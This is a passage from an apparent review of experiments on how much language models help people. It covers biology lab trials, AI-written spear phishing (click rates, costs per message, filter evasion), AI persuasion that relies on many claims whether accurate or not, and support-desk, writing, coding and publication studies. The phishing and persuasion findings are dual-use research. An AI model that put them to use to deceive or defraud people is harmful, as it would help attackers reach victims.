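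We would expect roughly this pattern if much of the benefit came from language. A loosely worded instruction can still be useful because the reader fills in the gaps, but a DNA sequence with a few wrong letters may not work, however well the model explains it. The pattern would also fit if the models contained more information about common techniques than about the particular materials in this laboratory. Participants had received no protocol that a model could translate or simplify, so even the clearest instructions had to contain knowledge the participants lacked.

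Neither paper reports participants' first language, so nobody can calculate whether second-language speakers gained more. Everyday English probably wasn't much of an obstacle for the ten people who answered the written questions, since four had degrees in English, English literature, communications or creative writing. In the laboratory trial, where everyone had to know enough English to follow technical instructions, the researchers recorded age, sex, ethnicity, education and experience in biology. They could easily have asked about first language too, although with a trial of this size they could have estimated any difference only roughly.

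Hong and colleagues gave 127 participants a pattern-based test of nonverbal reasoning at the end of the trial. People who did better on it were more likely to succeed at cell culture, and the relationship was about equally strong with and without models. So there was no sign that models helped people with lower scores catch up. A reading test in technical English before the trial would have allowed the same check for people who struggle with the language of the instructions.

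## Experiments on phishing and persuasion

A phishing email is made to look as if it comes from someone the reader trusts, so that the reader will click a link or give away a password. Such messages are the cleanest case for studying language uplift because the text is all that has to be produced, whereas a biology task also requires lab work after the model has finished writing. Researchers can randomly assign messages to recipients and count the clicks. Recipients don't know who or what wrote the message, so their expectations about AI can't affect the result much. The test is also close to the real task, since many employers already train staff with simulated phishing emails whose links lead to a page of advice.

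A click is only the first step towards harm, though, and a message can attract clicks for reasons other than good prose, such as a mention of the reader's own work or a more interesting subject. These experiments are hard to interpret mainly because the effects of such advantages are hard to separate from the effect of fluency.

### Personal and generic messages

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing messages on 7,741 employees of a German university during its regular security training. Each message was written by either a language model or a person, and was either generic (the same for everyone in a group) or personalized using public information about the recipient (*spear phishing*). This is the largest experiment to compare all four combinations. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote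 the human personalized messages, using the same kind of information as the model and spending seven minutes on each recipient.

| Message | Writer | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic | Language model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalized | Language model | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalized | Person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

(The 10.0% is a share of the 3,310 emails sent. As a share of those delivered, like the other rates, it would be 10.4%.)

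The two generic messages together drew clicks from 3.9% of recipients, and the model's did no better than the person's. With only one message from each, this is limited evidence about whether a model's prose has an advantage over a competent person's. The messages also differed in content, since the person's was a password-reset notice like those in earlier training exercises and the model's was a survey invitation. With thousands of recipients, the click rate for each message is fairly precise, but it doesn't show how another message from the same writer would do.

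Personalization clearly raised the click rate, but it's less clear by how much. The January 2026 manuscript gives a 2.74-fold increase, which matches the rate for all personalized messages, including those written by a person, divided by the rate for all generic ones (10.8% against 3.9%). *AI Goes Phishing*, a later notice from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, gives a 2.4-fold increase for the model's messages alone (10.0% against 4.1%). In their abstract for the USENIX Security conference in August, Czybik and colleagues write that personalization "almost triples" the click rate.

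All these figures compare different kinds of people, because only employees with public information online could receive a personalized message, while most generic messages went to employees without any. The researchers also sent generic messages to 600 randomly chosen people who had public information. Of the 547 delivered, 32 (5.9%) led to a click. The model's personalized messages were about 1.8 times as effective as these generic ones (95% interval roughly 1.25 to 2.5). This is the fairest estimate of what personalization by the model added, and it is well below the published figures.

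More information about a person didn't make the model's messages more effective. Among the third of recipients with the longest profiles, 6.3% clicked, compared with over 12% in each of the other two thirds. These people don't seem to have been more careful in general, because they clicked on generic messages about as often as the others. Czybik and colleagues think the model turned long profiles into vaguer messages.

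The human writer's messages had a higher click rate than the model's. Only 99 were delivered, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the model's rate. The researchers used small models run on their own hardware, so a leading model might come closer. BIFOLD also argues that the true effect of AI personalization is probably larger, because the recipients had had security training and knew that a test was coming. That would explain low click rates, but a warning makes people more careful with generic messages too, so it doesn't follow that the ratio of personalized to generic click rates is too low.

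### Whether models match human experts

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found no such gap between people and models. The researchers recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, who agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but weren't told that these would imitate phishing. In the control group, which received ordinary spam, 12% clicked. The click rate was 54% for messages written by human experts, 54% for messages that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote without human help, and 56% when people could correct the model's work.

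The groups were too small to establish the researchers' conclusion that the model performed on par with the experts. The 54% click rate in each group was 13 clicks out of 24 in one and 14 out of 26 in the other. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 28 percentage points in the experts' favour to 27 in the model's, so the model could be much better or much worse than the experts.

The experts also sent a less personal message, about a cross-disciplinary research project broad enough to interest many recipients, while the model's emails mentioned each person's own projects and interests. About 40% of the answers from the two AI groups named personalization as a reason to trust the email, against about 20% in the expert group. Personal detail may therefore have made up for the model's weaker skill. That would fit the German result, where the person and the model worked from similar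 information and the person did far better. This is only one possible explanation, because the two experiments also used different models and very different recipients.

The gap between the 12% and 54% click rates is even harder to interpret. For the control message, Heiding and colleagues took spam from their own inboxes and reworded it until email programs stopped blocking it. It differed from the other messages in subject, personal detail and persuasive technique as well as writing quality, and nobody can tell from the click rates how much each difference contributed.

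### The cost of a message

The strongest argument that models help phishers is that they make personalized messages cheap. Czybik and colleagues estimate that they spent about $120 on searching and computing for 4,010 personalized messages, or three cents each. Heiding and colleagues estimate about four cents each for theirs. Doing the same work by hand took seven minutes per message in the first experiment and 34 minutes in the second, where the manual test was small and had only four targets. The time a model saves therefore depends a lot on how thorough the person would have been.

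Phishing messages that take little effort to write can be worth sending even if each one works less well. Czybik and colleagues' expert needed nearly 12 hours to write 100 messages, which produced 24 clicks. In the same time, their system could write about 930 messages on a single graphics processor, which would produce about 93 clicks at a 10% click rate. The expert's messages were more than twice as likely to be clicked, but the system would get almost four times as many clicks without taking up anyone's time. The expert is still the better choice for an attacker who wants to reach one particular executive.

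In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, having people check the model's work took an average of 2 minutes and 41 seconds per message and brought no visible benefit. The checkers changed the text of about half the messages, usually by only one or a few words. The click rate was two percentage points higher with checking, a difference of less than one click in a group of 25.

The figure of a few cents excludes the cost of building the system, which Heiding and colleagues put at about 260 hours of work, or $16,000. They also estimate that automation can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. They calculated this from an assumed share of clicks that end in a payment. They found no credible data on that share, so they used the rates at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers, from 0.6% to 7.9%. If stealing from someone who has clicked takes further skilled work, cheap messages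 will raise profits by less than they estimate.

Defenders can use language models as well. The German university's commercial spam filter flagged only one of 3,949 test emails, and the researchers had to switch off its protection for the experiment itself. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious emails were, and it caught about 97% of 363 phishing emails without flagging any of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show that such a filter would be usable, because one that wrongly blocked a tenth of all legitimate mail would still have about a 15% chance of flagging none of them.

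### What fluency is worth to someone who lacks it

Both experiments compare models with people who already write well. They therefore show what a competent writer gains from a model, which is mostly personalization at a low price. A swindler who barely speaks the reader's language should gain more, because the model also corrects the language. With invented click rates:

| Message (invented numbers) | Click rate |
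|---|---|
| Generic, in poor English | 2% |
| Generic, in fluent English | 4% |
| Personalized, in fluent English | 10% |

A fluent sender who starts using a model goes from 4% to 10%, a gain of 6 percentage points. A sender with poor English goes from 2% to 10%, a gain of 8 points, and the extra 2 points come from fluency alone. This extra gain is zero if readers don't mind bad English. The German experiment has no equivalent of the first row, so it can't measure the extra gain.

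The evidence for the common assumption that mistakes give phishing away is weaker than one might expect. *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018) describes a test at a university in which researchers deliberately put spelling errors and other warning signs into their messages. Many recipients clicked anyway. The researchers guessed that the errors weren't decisive for many of them, but couldn't confirm this because nobody received the same messages without the errors.

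Heiding and colleagues produced a similar comparison by accident. A formatting mistake exposed the full link address in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and the click rate for those was 72%. The overall rate was 54%, so the rate for the other 13 must have been about 38%. With groups this small, the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the visible flaw put readers off.

In *Phish Out of Water*, Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested 26 warning signs, grouped into five types, on more than 50,000 Walmart employees, and 7.22% clicked. In preliminary results from a follow-up survey of nearly 3,000 participants, the type of warning sign made no difference to clicking. This result compares warning signs only with one another, so a message in perfect English could still attract more clicks than a message with any of them.

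Language may still matter despite these results. A few spelling mistakes in an otherwise natural email are a much smaller handicap than sentences a native speaker would never write. Fluency may also matter more once a victim replies and the scammer has to keep up a conversation, but none of these experiments went beyond the first message.

There is even less evidence for languages other than English. Czybik and colleagues' generic message from the model contained both English and the local language, so they couldn't compare the two. *PhishLLM* (Meléndez, Ptaszynski and Masui, 2026) had models write phishing emails in Japanese but tested them only on detection software, so it doesn't show whether Japanese readers would have believed them. The best detectors were about 95% accurate, while earlier work on English had reached 99.4%. The data differ, so these figures aren't directly comparable,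 but if the gap is real, a sender writing in Japanese would face weaker filters.

Meléndez and colleagues first trained the models on 20 real Japanese phishing emails, excluding any that showed traces of translation software. That was reasonable for their purpose, but the excluded emails would have been the most useful for measuring uplift, because they show what senders without Japanese could manage before language models. Czybik and colleagues and Heiding and colleagues didn't include older translation software either, so their results can't show what a chatbot adds to it.

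Researchers could run the missing experiment without involving fraud. They could ask many people with limited English to write a survey invitation, some without help, some with an older translator and some with a language model. They could then send the invitations to randomly chosen readers and count how many accept. Using many writers would avoid judging each method by a single message. To separate the effect of the model's better wording from that of any arguments it adds, they could also keep the content fixed, as Feld and colleagues tried to do with economics papers.

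Companies that sell phishing protection publish many figures, but these don't show how much damage personalization causes. Czybik and colleagues quote Barracuda Networks' figure that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. The company has an interest in making the threat look serious. Attackers also presumably save personalized messages for the most valuable targets and put more work into them, so the figure can't separate the effect of personalization from the effects of target and effort.

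### Persuasion in conversation

Honest campaigners can use the same persuasive abilities. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, with a total of 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a person or a model, which typically lasted 14 minutes. They weren't told which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

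The models moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. Every human group did worse:

| Human persuaders | Gain over control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

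The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their average effect rose by only 1 point, which could be chance, and was still 4.1 points below the AI's.

These experiments compare AI alone with people alone, while uplift is about what a person can do with AI. The two are nearly the same here, because someone who wants to persuade a stranger by text can hand the conversation over to the AI. The third column shows what each kind of person would gain by doing so. An ordinary online worker would gain almost twice as much as an elite debater.

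The models' lead seems to come from how much they write. They answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned dropped nearly twice as far as their ratings of how understood they felt.

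Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. This correlation between group averages would be weaker for single conversations. The limits on the models provide better evidence because participants were randomly assigned to the limited models. But the researchers restricted length and speed together, so it is unclear which one mattered, or whether the claims themselves persuaded people. The researchers also instructed the models to persuade by giving information, so a model with other instructions might depend less on the number of facts.

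Most of the models' lead comes from knowledge and speed rather than persuasive style. Earlier work had suggested that models persuade partly by sounding certain, but here they used fewer exaggerating or intensifying words than people did, and accounting for such wording didn't reduce their lead. The speed advantage is partly a language advantage, because no person can type 294 readable words in a second. All the participants were fluent in English, and a persuader who writes English slowly would probably gain more from a model than the table shows.

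Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. Someone who doesn't care about accuracy can therefore use this ability as easily as someone who does.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They first talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective is based on these figures, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1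 pence. The canvassers were presumably more used to talking to people than typing to them, and the software stopped them from pasting in prepared answers.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from the first three experiments again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When people from the donation experiment received a new bonus four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave. A fundraiser or a swindler may need to influence someone for only a few minutes, but a political campaign needs the effect to last until the vote. The campaign would have to hold conversations close to election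 day or repeat them, and these experiments didn't test whether repetition helps. Participants were also paid to stay in the conversation, while a campaign would have to get strangers to reply.

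## Experiments on writing, office work and programming

Trials of office work can use real tasks, such as writing a memo or answering a customer, because these tasks are harmless, whereas trials in biology use safe substitutes. In an influential early experiment, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave some participants ChatGPT for professional writing. Cut The SaaS's *Generative AI Can Enhance the Quality of Professional Writing by 18%* (2024) describes the participants as college-educated professionals in fields such as marketing and consulting, who each did two tasks related to their occupation. People with ChatGPT wrote faster and better, and the weaker writers gained the most.

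A weak memo can come from poor ideas, poor organization or haste as well as from poor English, so this result isn't necessarily evidence of help with language.

### Academic and professional writing

Ratkovic, Gschwend and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing GPT for Enhanced Academic Writing*, scored language and content separately. They invited 22 early-career social scientists to a three-day event and randomly gave some of them unrestricted access to GPT-4. Faculty and postdoctoral researchers rated the participants' manuscripts on six qualities before and after the event. Access to GPT-4 raised clarity scores by 0.49 points (p = 0.009) and coherence scores by 0.43 points (p = 0.036). It had no significant effect on originality, methodological rigour, depth of analysis or use of the literature.

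We would expect this pattern if GPT-4 helped with language and little else. But three days is a short time to improve a study's methods, with or without AI, and a trial with 22 people can easily miss moderate effects. The two positive results are also less certain than they look. *Lessons from an AI-Sprint* (Wendering, Ratcovic and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial was preregistered, but the researchers tested six qualities. A simple correction for multiple tests divides the 0.05 threshold by six, to 0.0083. Even the result for clarity narrowly misses that threshold, unless the published p-values already include a correction.

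The class project at Carnegie Mellon University directly compared first- and second-language students. Its 27 graduate students learned to use chatbots for research and editing, and each wrote one policy memo without AI and then another with it. Their average reported time fell from 192 minutes to 67, and their average grade rose from B+ to A. Neither change differed significantly between the two groups.

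Every student wrote the first memo without AI and the second with it, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The instructor randomly assigned each student's policy scenario for each memo, which controls for differences in difficulty but not for practice. Having half the class use AI for the first memo instead would have helped separate the effect of AI from that of practice.

The class was too small to reveal anything but a large difference between the language groups. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the analysis could have missed second-language students gaining 9 grade points more or 9 fewer than their classmates. The average gain for the whole class was only about 6 points.

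### Customer service

*Generative AI at Work*, the largest study of AI and workers' English, follows 5,172 customer support agents who answered small American businesses' technical questions by chat. About 80% of the agents worked in the Philippines. Their employer introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore, and linked to technical documents.

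The employer couldn't train everyone at once, so agents on the same team got the assistant at different times. This *staggered rollout* let the researchers compare agents who already had it with agents who didn't. They estimated

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + β·AIᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

where yᵢₜ is the number of problems agent *i* resolved per hour in month *t*. The term αᵢ stands for the agent's usual level, δₜ for anything that affected all agents that month, such as tax season, and Xᵢₜ for time in the job. AIᵢₜ is 1 once the agent has the assistant and 0 before, εᵢₜ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained, and β is the estimated effect. Suppose one agent goes from 2.0 to 2.5 problems an hour after getting the assistant, while a colleague without it goes from 2.0 to 2.2 over the same months. The method credits the assistant with 0.3.

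The actual estimate was also 0.30 problems an hour, or 15%. Without the adjustment for each agent's usual level and time in the job, it would have been 24%, partly because the agents who got the assistant were already more productive. The adjustment assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the assistant. The evidence is therefore weaker than a randomized trial's, but a pilot with about 50 agents, half of them chosen at random to get the assistant, gave similar results. However, the researchers had no data on the pilot's control group, so they compared the chosen agents with everyone else who lacked the assistant.

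Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more problems per hour, a much larger gain than the average. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents gained little, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. The developer had given extra weight to top performers' chats when training the model, so other agents may have picked up top performers' habits from the assistant, while top performers had less to learn from it.

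The agents' English also improved. The researchers had another language model, Google's Gemini, score the chats from 1 to 5 for how easy they were to understand and how much they read like the writing of a native speaker of American English. Both scores rose after agents got the assistant, and more so in the Philippines than in the United States. Most agents had scored between about 4.3 and 4.7 beforehand, so they had limited room to improve. Agents can send the assistant's suggestions unchanged, so the scores partly measure the assistant's English. A language model may also give higher scores to text written by another one.

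The assistant may have made agents faster for reasons other than improving their English. It shortened chats by 15% when an agent had rarely met the type of problem before and by 10% when the agent met it often, after adjusting for how common the problem was overall. The difference suggests that the assistant supplied knowledge. Knowledge is a weaker explanation for the 10% reduction, since agents already know how to handle problems they see often. Ready-made wording probably accounts for some of that reduction, but it saves native speakers typing too.

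A randomized trial at the Chinese company Alibaba shows that weaker workers can gain more than stronger ones even when they presumably face no foreign-language barrier. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 support agents with less than a year in the job who chatted with customers in Chinese. For four weeks in early 2024, about half had an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution at the start of each chat. The control group kept the usual tools, including a searchable library of standard replies.

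Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify a problem by 8.2% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. It raised customers' ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. Customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues think the assistant improved diagnosis and communication but couldn't change what the agents were allowed to offer.

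The researchers also divided agents into fifths according to their ratings before the trial:

| Agents by earlier rating | Time to identify the problem | Length of chat | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.6% | −5.9% | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | −11.0% | not significant | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | −11.5% | −2.3% | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | −7.4% | not significant | not significant |
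| Top fifth | −4.0% | not significant | −0.28 |

The top fifth of agents had negative uplift, although they too identified problems faster. Their customers were slightly more likely to return with the same problem. Agents handle several chats at once, and the best agents seemed to spend more time away from each conversation when they used the assistant. Ni and colleagues suggest that this disrupted a routine that had worked well. They found little sign of blind trust in the AI, since the top fifth used its suggestions least.

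The effects on ratings may be exaggerated at both ends of the table. An agent with very low ratings in one month has probably had some bad luck and will tend to improve the next month without any help, while an agent with very high ratings will tend to do worse. Comparing agents only with control agents from the same fifth would remove this effect. The paper's main equations instead adjust everyone for one common daily trend, so these natural changes could look like effects of AI.

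The results show signs of such a problem. If the effect in the fourth of the five groups was close to zero, the five effects average about 0.16 points, nearly four times the overall result of 0.042. Unequal numbers of rated workdays in the groups could explain part of that gap. However, Ni and colleagues report that the pattern also holds when they group agents by other measures, such as speed. Weaker agents probably gained more, as in *Generative AI at Work*, but the effect sizes in the last column are doubtful.

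Skilled workers can also do worse with a model's help. *Generative AI at Work* cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-4 improved management consultants' answers on some tasks but could worsen them on tasks outside its abilities. Consultants who can't tell which kind of task they have may do better without the model.

### Operating software in ordinary words

The need to write exact commands for software is also a language barrier. People can now describe a program in ordinary words and have a model write all of it, which is often called *vibe coding* when they accept the code without reading it closely. This could give a large uplift to someone who can't program at all. But such a person can judge only what the program visibly does, and a program that appears to work can still leave its users' passwords open to theft.

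*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to detect this problem. Participants have to find and repair a security flaw in a piece of software, sometimes with a model and sometimes without. They can run visible tests as often as they like. After they submit the repair, hidden tests check whether the same flaw can be exploited in other ways. The researchers call a repair a *fake fix* if it passes the visible tests of ordinary function but fails any of the security tests, and they expect more fake fixes when participants use AI.

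A pilot with eight PhD students had slightly opposite results. The students submitted 16 repairs in each condition. With AI, eight repairs passed the ordinary tests and eight passed all the security tests, compared with nine and seven without AI. Both fake fixes were made without AI. Repairs took an average of 13.8 minutes with the model and 15.6 without. All these differences could easily be due to chance, and the students used GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old. The planned main trial has 60 freelance developers and somewhat newer models.

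The pilot shows little about people who can't program, because all eight students had some experience with Python, the programming language used. The website also offered them a ready-made request to copy into the model. Someone building software alone would have to work out what to ask for, and might not think to mention security.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one beginner for almost a year as she tried hacking puzzles with an AI agent that could plan an attack and run the necessary tools. She was one of the paper's two authors, a computer science student with about six years of experience running computer systems. She found it easier to start because the agent gave her an overview and a structure to work in. The study is useful for seeing where a technically trained beginner gets stuck, but it can't measure uplift, because she didn't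 attempt a matching set of puzzles without the agent, and about two thirds of the 29 people she was compared with on the same puzzles had experience using AI in their own work.

### Experienced programmers

Programmers who already know the commands have less to gain from plain-language requests, but a model can still save them typing. In an experiment by Peng and colleagues (2023), summarized in *Generative AI at Work*, software engineers with GitHub Copilot wrote a simple web server twice as fast as engineers without it. This task is self-contained and has many published examples, unlike changing a large program that its developers have worked on for years.

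In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied sixteen developers doing 246 tasks in software projects they had known for five years on average. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

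The developers didn't notice that AI had slowed them down. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. On a task that takes an hour without AI, they would have thought they needed 48 minutes when they needed 71. A likely reason is that they knew their projects too well for the model to add much, but still had to explain what they wanted and check the result. Similar misjudgements could affect other studies that rely on self-reported times. The students at Carnegie Mellon, for example, recorded their own writing time, and people who like a tool may underestimate how long they spend with it.

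METR, the organisation that ran this trial, later repeated it with newer tools. Developers from the first trial who took part again were an estimated 18% faster with AI (with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and newly recruited developers were an estimated 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower), so neither result rules out a slowdown. METR thinks AI tools probably sped up developers by late 2025, but it can't tell by how much.

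One reason is that some developers refused to work without AI. The trial may also be missing the tasks that AI speeds up most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis, supports this second concern. It estimates a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers kept many such tasks out of the trial, the average was too low. The reanalysis can't show by how much, because nobody measured the missing tasks.

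METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes another problem, which is that many developers now run several AI agents at once. Suppose a task used to take a developer 60 minutes. With three agents, she works on three tasks at the same time and finishes them all in 90 minutes instead of three hours. A trial that timed each task separately would show a slowdown of 50%, even though her output had doubled.

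Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's own judgement. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. They expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. METR tentatively doubts the size of these estimates. Its staff gave the lowest figures of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed.

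Faster work by one person can also create more work for others. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking developers' work. Individual output rose, but the time colleagues spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer rose several times faster. The data come from ordinary work without a randomized comparison, so other changes in these teams may be partly responsible. Still, a trial that only measures the time until a developer hands in the code would miss the extra reviewing and bugs.

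### Performance with the tool and skill without it

Nearly all these results describe what people can do while they have the model. Whether they have learned anything is a separate question, and answering it requires a test without AI for everyone:

lasting effect = E[score without AI, after practice with AI] − E[score without AI, after practice without AI]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that students who practise with a chatbot average 80 on an essay written with its help and 62 on one written alone, while students who practise without it average 65 on both. The chatbot raises the first score by 15 points but lowers the second, which measures the students' unaided skill, by 3. That loss may not matter to a freelancer who will always have the chatbot, but it should matter to a student preparing for a supervised exam.

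When occasional technical failures cut off the AI assistant's suggestions, the support agents in *Generative AI at Work* were still more productive than before they first had the assistant. The effect was strongest among agents who had used it longer and followed its suggestions more closely. This suggests that they learned from the suggestions, but agents chose how closely to follow them, and those who followed most closely may also have been the most eager to learn. The result is about productivity, so it doesn't show whether the agents' English also stayed better.

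By contrast, Schachner and Wachter cite a study in which people who used AI for tasks with an unfamiliar software library learned less and weren't significantly faster. Both results may be right. The support agents saw thousands of suggested replies to similar problems and had to decide whether to send each one, while someone who gets working code for a new library has less reason to study it.

The evidence on language learners is thin. Liang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *AI-assisted writing's differential impact on EFL learners and implications for adaptive instruction*, divided 17 Chinese university students into three groups by their level of English. The weakest group's writing improved significantly after training with AI, while the other two groups improved very little. Each group had only about six people, so a few individuals could produce this result, and the weakest students would probably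 have improved somewhat with any extra practice. The weak and intermediate students relied on AI mainly to make up for gaps in their English, while the strongest kept refining their requests until the text matched what they wanted to say.

The second-language students at Carnegie Mellon became more confident in their writing. They rated their own competence at 3.1 at the start of the course and 3.7 at the end, while the figures for their classmates were 4.3 and 4.1. The course didn't include a final assignment without AI, so nobody knows whether their writing also improved.

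*Does using LLMs in daily life help or hinder learning a second language?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial better suited to the question. Participants are randomly assigned to use either chatbots such as ChatGPT or basic correction software such as Grammarly for six months, and everyone writes an English essay each month. Both groups have help with grammar and spelling, so the trial can show how a chatbot affects learning compared with an older language tool. After the first month, the researchers could report only that people used the tools in very different ways. The essays will measure lasting skill only if participants write them without help.

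## What publication and trade records show

Publication records cover millions of papers over several years, so they can help show whether scientists who use models go on to publish more. A trial can't easily show this, though it can measure how a model changes one memo or one essay. But nobody assigned AI access at random to the scientists in these records. Authors also rarely say whether they used a model, so researchers have to infer it from the text.

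### Papers per author

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. Preprints are papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review. About 1.2 million came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 676,000 from SSRN (social sciences and law) and 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology).

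To detect AI assistance, the researchers counted how often each word appeared in abstracts from before 2023. They then had GPT-3.5 rewrite those abstracts to see how the word frequencies changed. They counted a later abstract as AI-assisted if its wording was close enough to that of the rewritten abstracts.

An author becomes an "adopter" in the month of her first AI-assisted abstract and remains one afterwards. The researchers then compared adopters with similar authors who hadn't adopted, much as *Generative AI at Work* compared support agents with and without the assistant. This kind of comparison is called an *event study*. Here it measures proportional growth in monthly output:

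effect = (adopters' output after ÷ before) ÷ (non-adopters' output after ÷ before) − 1

If adopters' output grows by 50% while non-adopters' output grows by 10%, the effect is 1.5 ÷ 1.1 − 1, or about 36%.

The actual estimates cover 168,553 authors and leave out the core fields of AI research, which were growing quickly anyway:

| Increase in preprints after adoption | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
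| All adopters | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 37.7% or 43.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

The paper's arXiv figure for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions is 43.0% in the main text but 37.7% in a chart caption. In the caption, 43.0% is the figure for all authors with East Asian names, wherever they work. The caption is more specific, so 37.7% is probably right.

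If both groups of authors got the same general help from models, the difference in their output growth would measure help with English as a foreign language. On bioRxiv, output grew by a factor of 1.893 in one group and 1.400 in the other, so the first factor was 35% larger. The same calculation gives 29% for SSRN and 11% for arXiv, using the lower figure.

But authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries also gained 24% to 46%, and most of them presumably didn't need help with a foreign language. Much of the increase must therefore come from something else, such as faster drafting, help with programming, or a flaw in the method.

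Another comparison only partly supports the language explanation. Researchers with Asian names who work in English-speaking countries probably know English better, on average, than those who work in Asia, so they should gain less. The difference in gains between the two groups was statistically significant only on bioRxiv.

### Whether AI caused the increase

Kusumegi and colleagues write that they "do not provide causal identification", but they conclude that using language models "accelerates manuscript output". The first statement is safer, mainly because of how they date adoption.

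Suppose a biologist starts using a model for all her writing in January 2023 but has nothing to submit until September, when a large project ends and she posts three preprints in four months. The method dates her adoption to September. The eight months without a submission count as "before" and the next four as "after", so her output seems to jump even if the model didn't speed her up. Comparing her with non-adopters removes this bias only if their "after" period also begins with a submission.

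Detection errors can have a similar effect. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of abstracts (a hypothetical rate), an author who writes two papers has about a 10% chance of being mislabeled as an adopter, and an author who writes ten has about a 40% chance. The method is therefore more likely to label productive authors as adopters. The detector also can't identify which member of a team used the model, and it misses people who heavily edit a model's text. Counting these missed users as non-adopters would make a real effect look smaller.

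Authors may also start using a model for a reason that would raise their output anyway, such as a new job or a coming promotion decision. More preprints don't always mean more research, since authors can split the same work into more papers or join more teams.

Kusumegi and colleagues found a positive association with every detection method and threshold they tried, though its size varied. That makes it less likely that one arbitrary choice produced the result. The timing problem remains, because every version of the analysis dates adoption from a submitted paper.

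The gap between the language groups is probably more reliable than the increase within either group. If the timing problem inflates both groups' growth by the same factor, dividing one by the other cancels that factor. It won't cancel if the detector works better on one group's writing, or if one group tends to submit papers in bursts.

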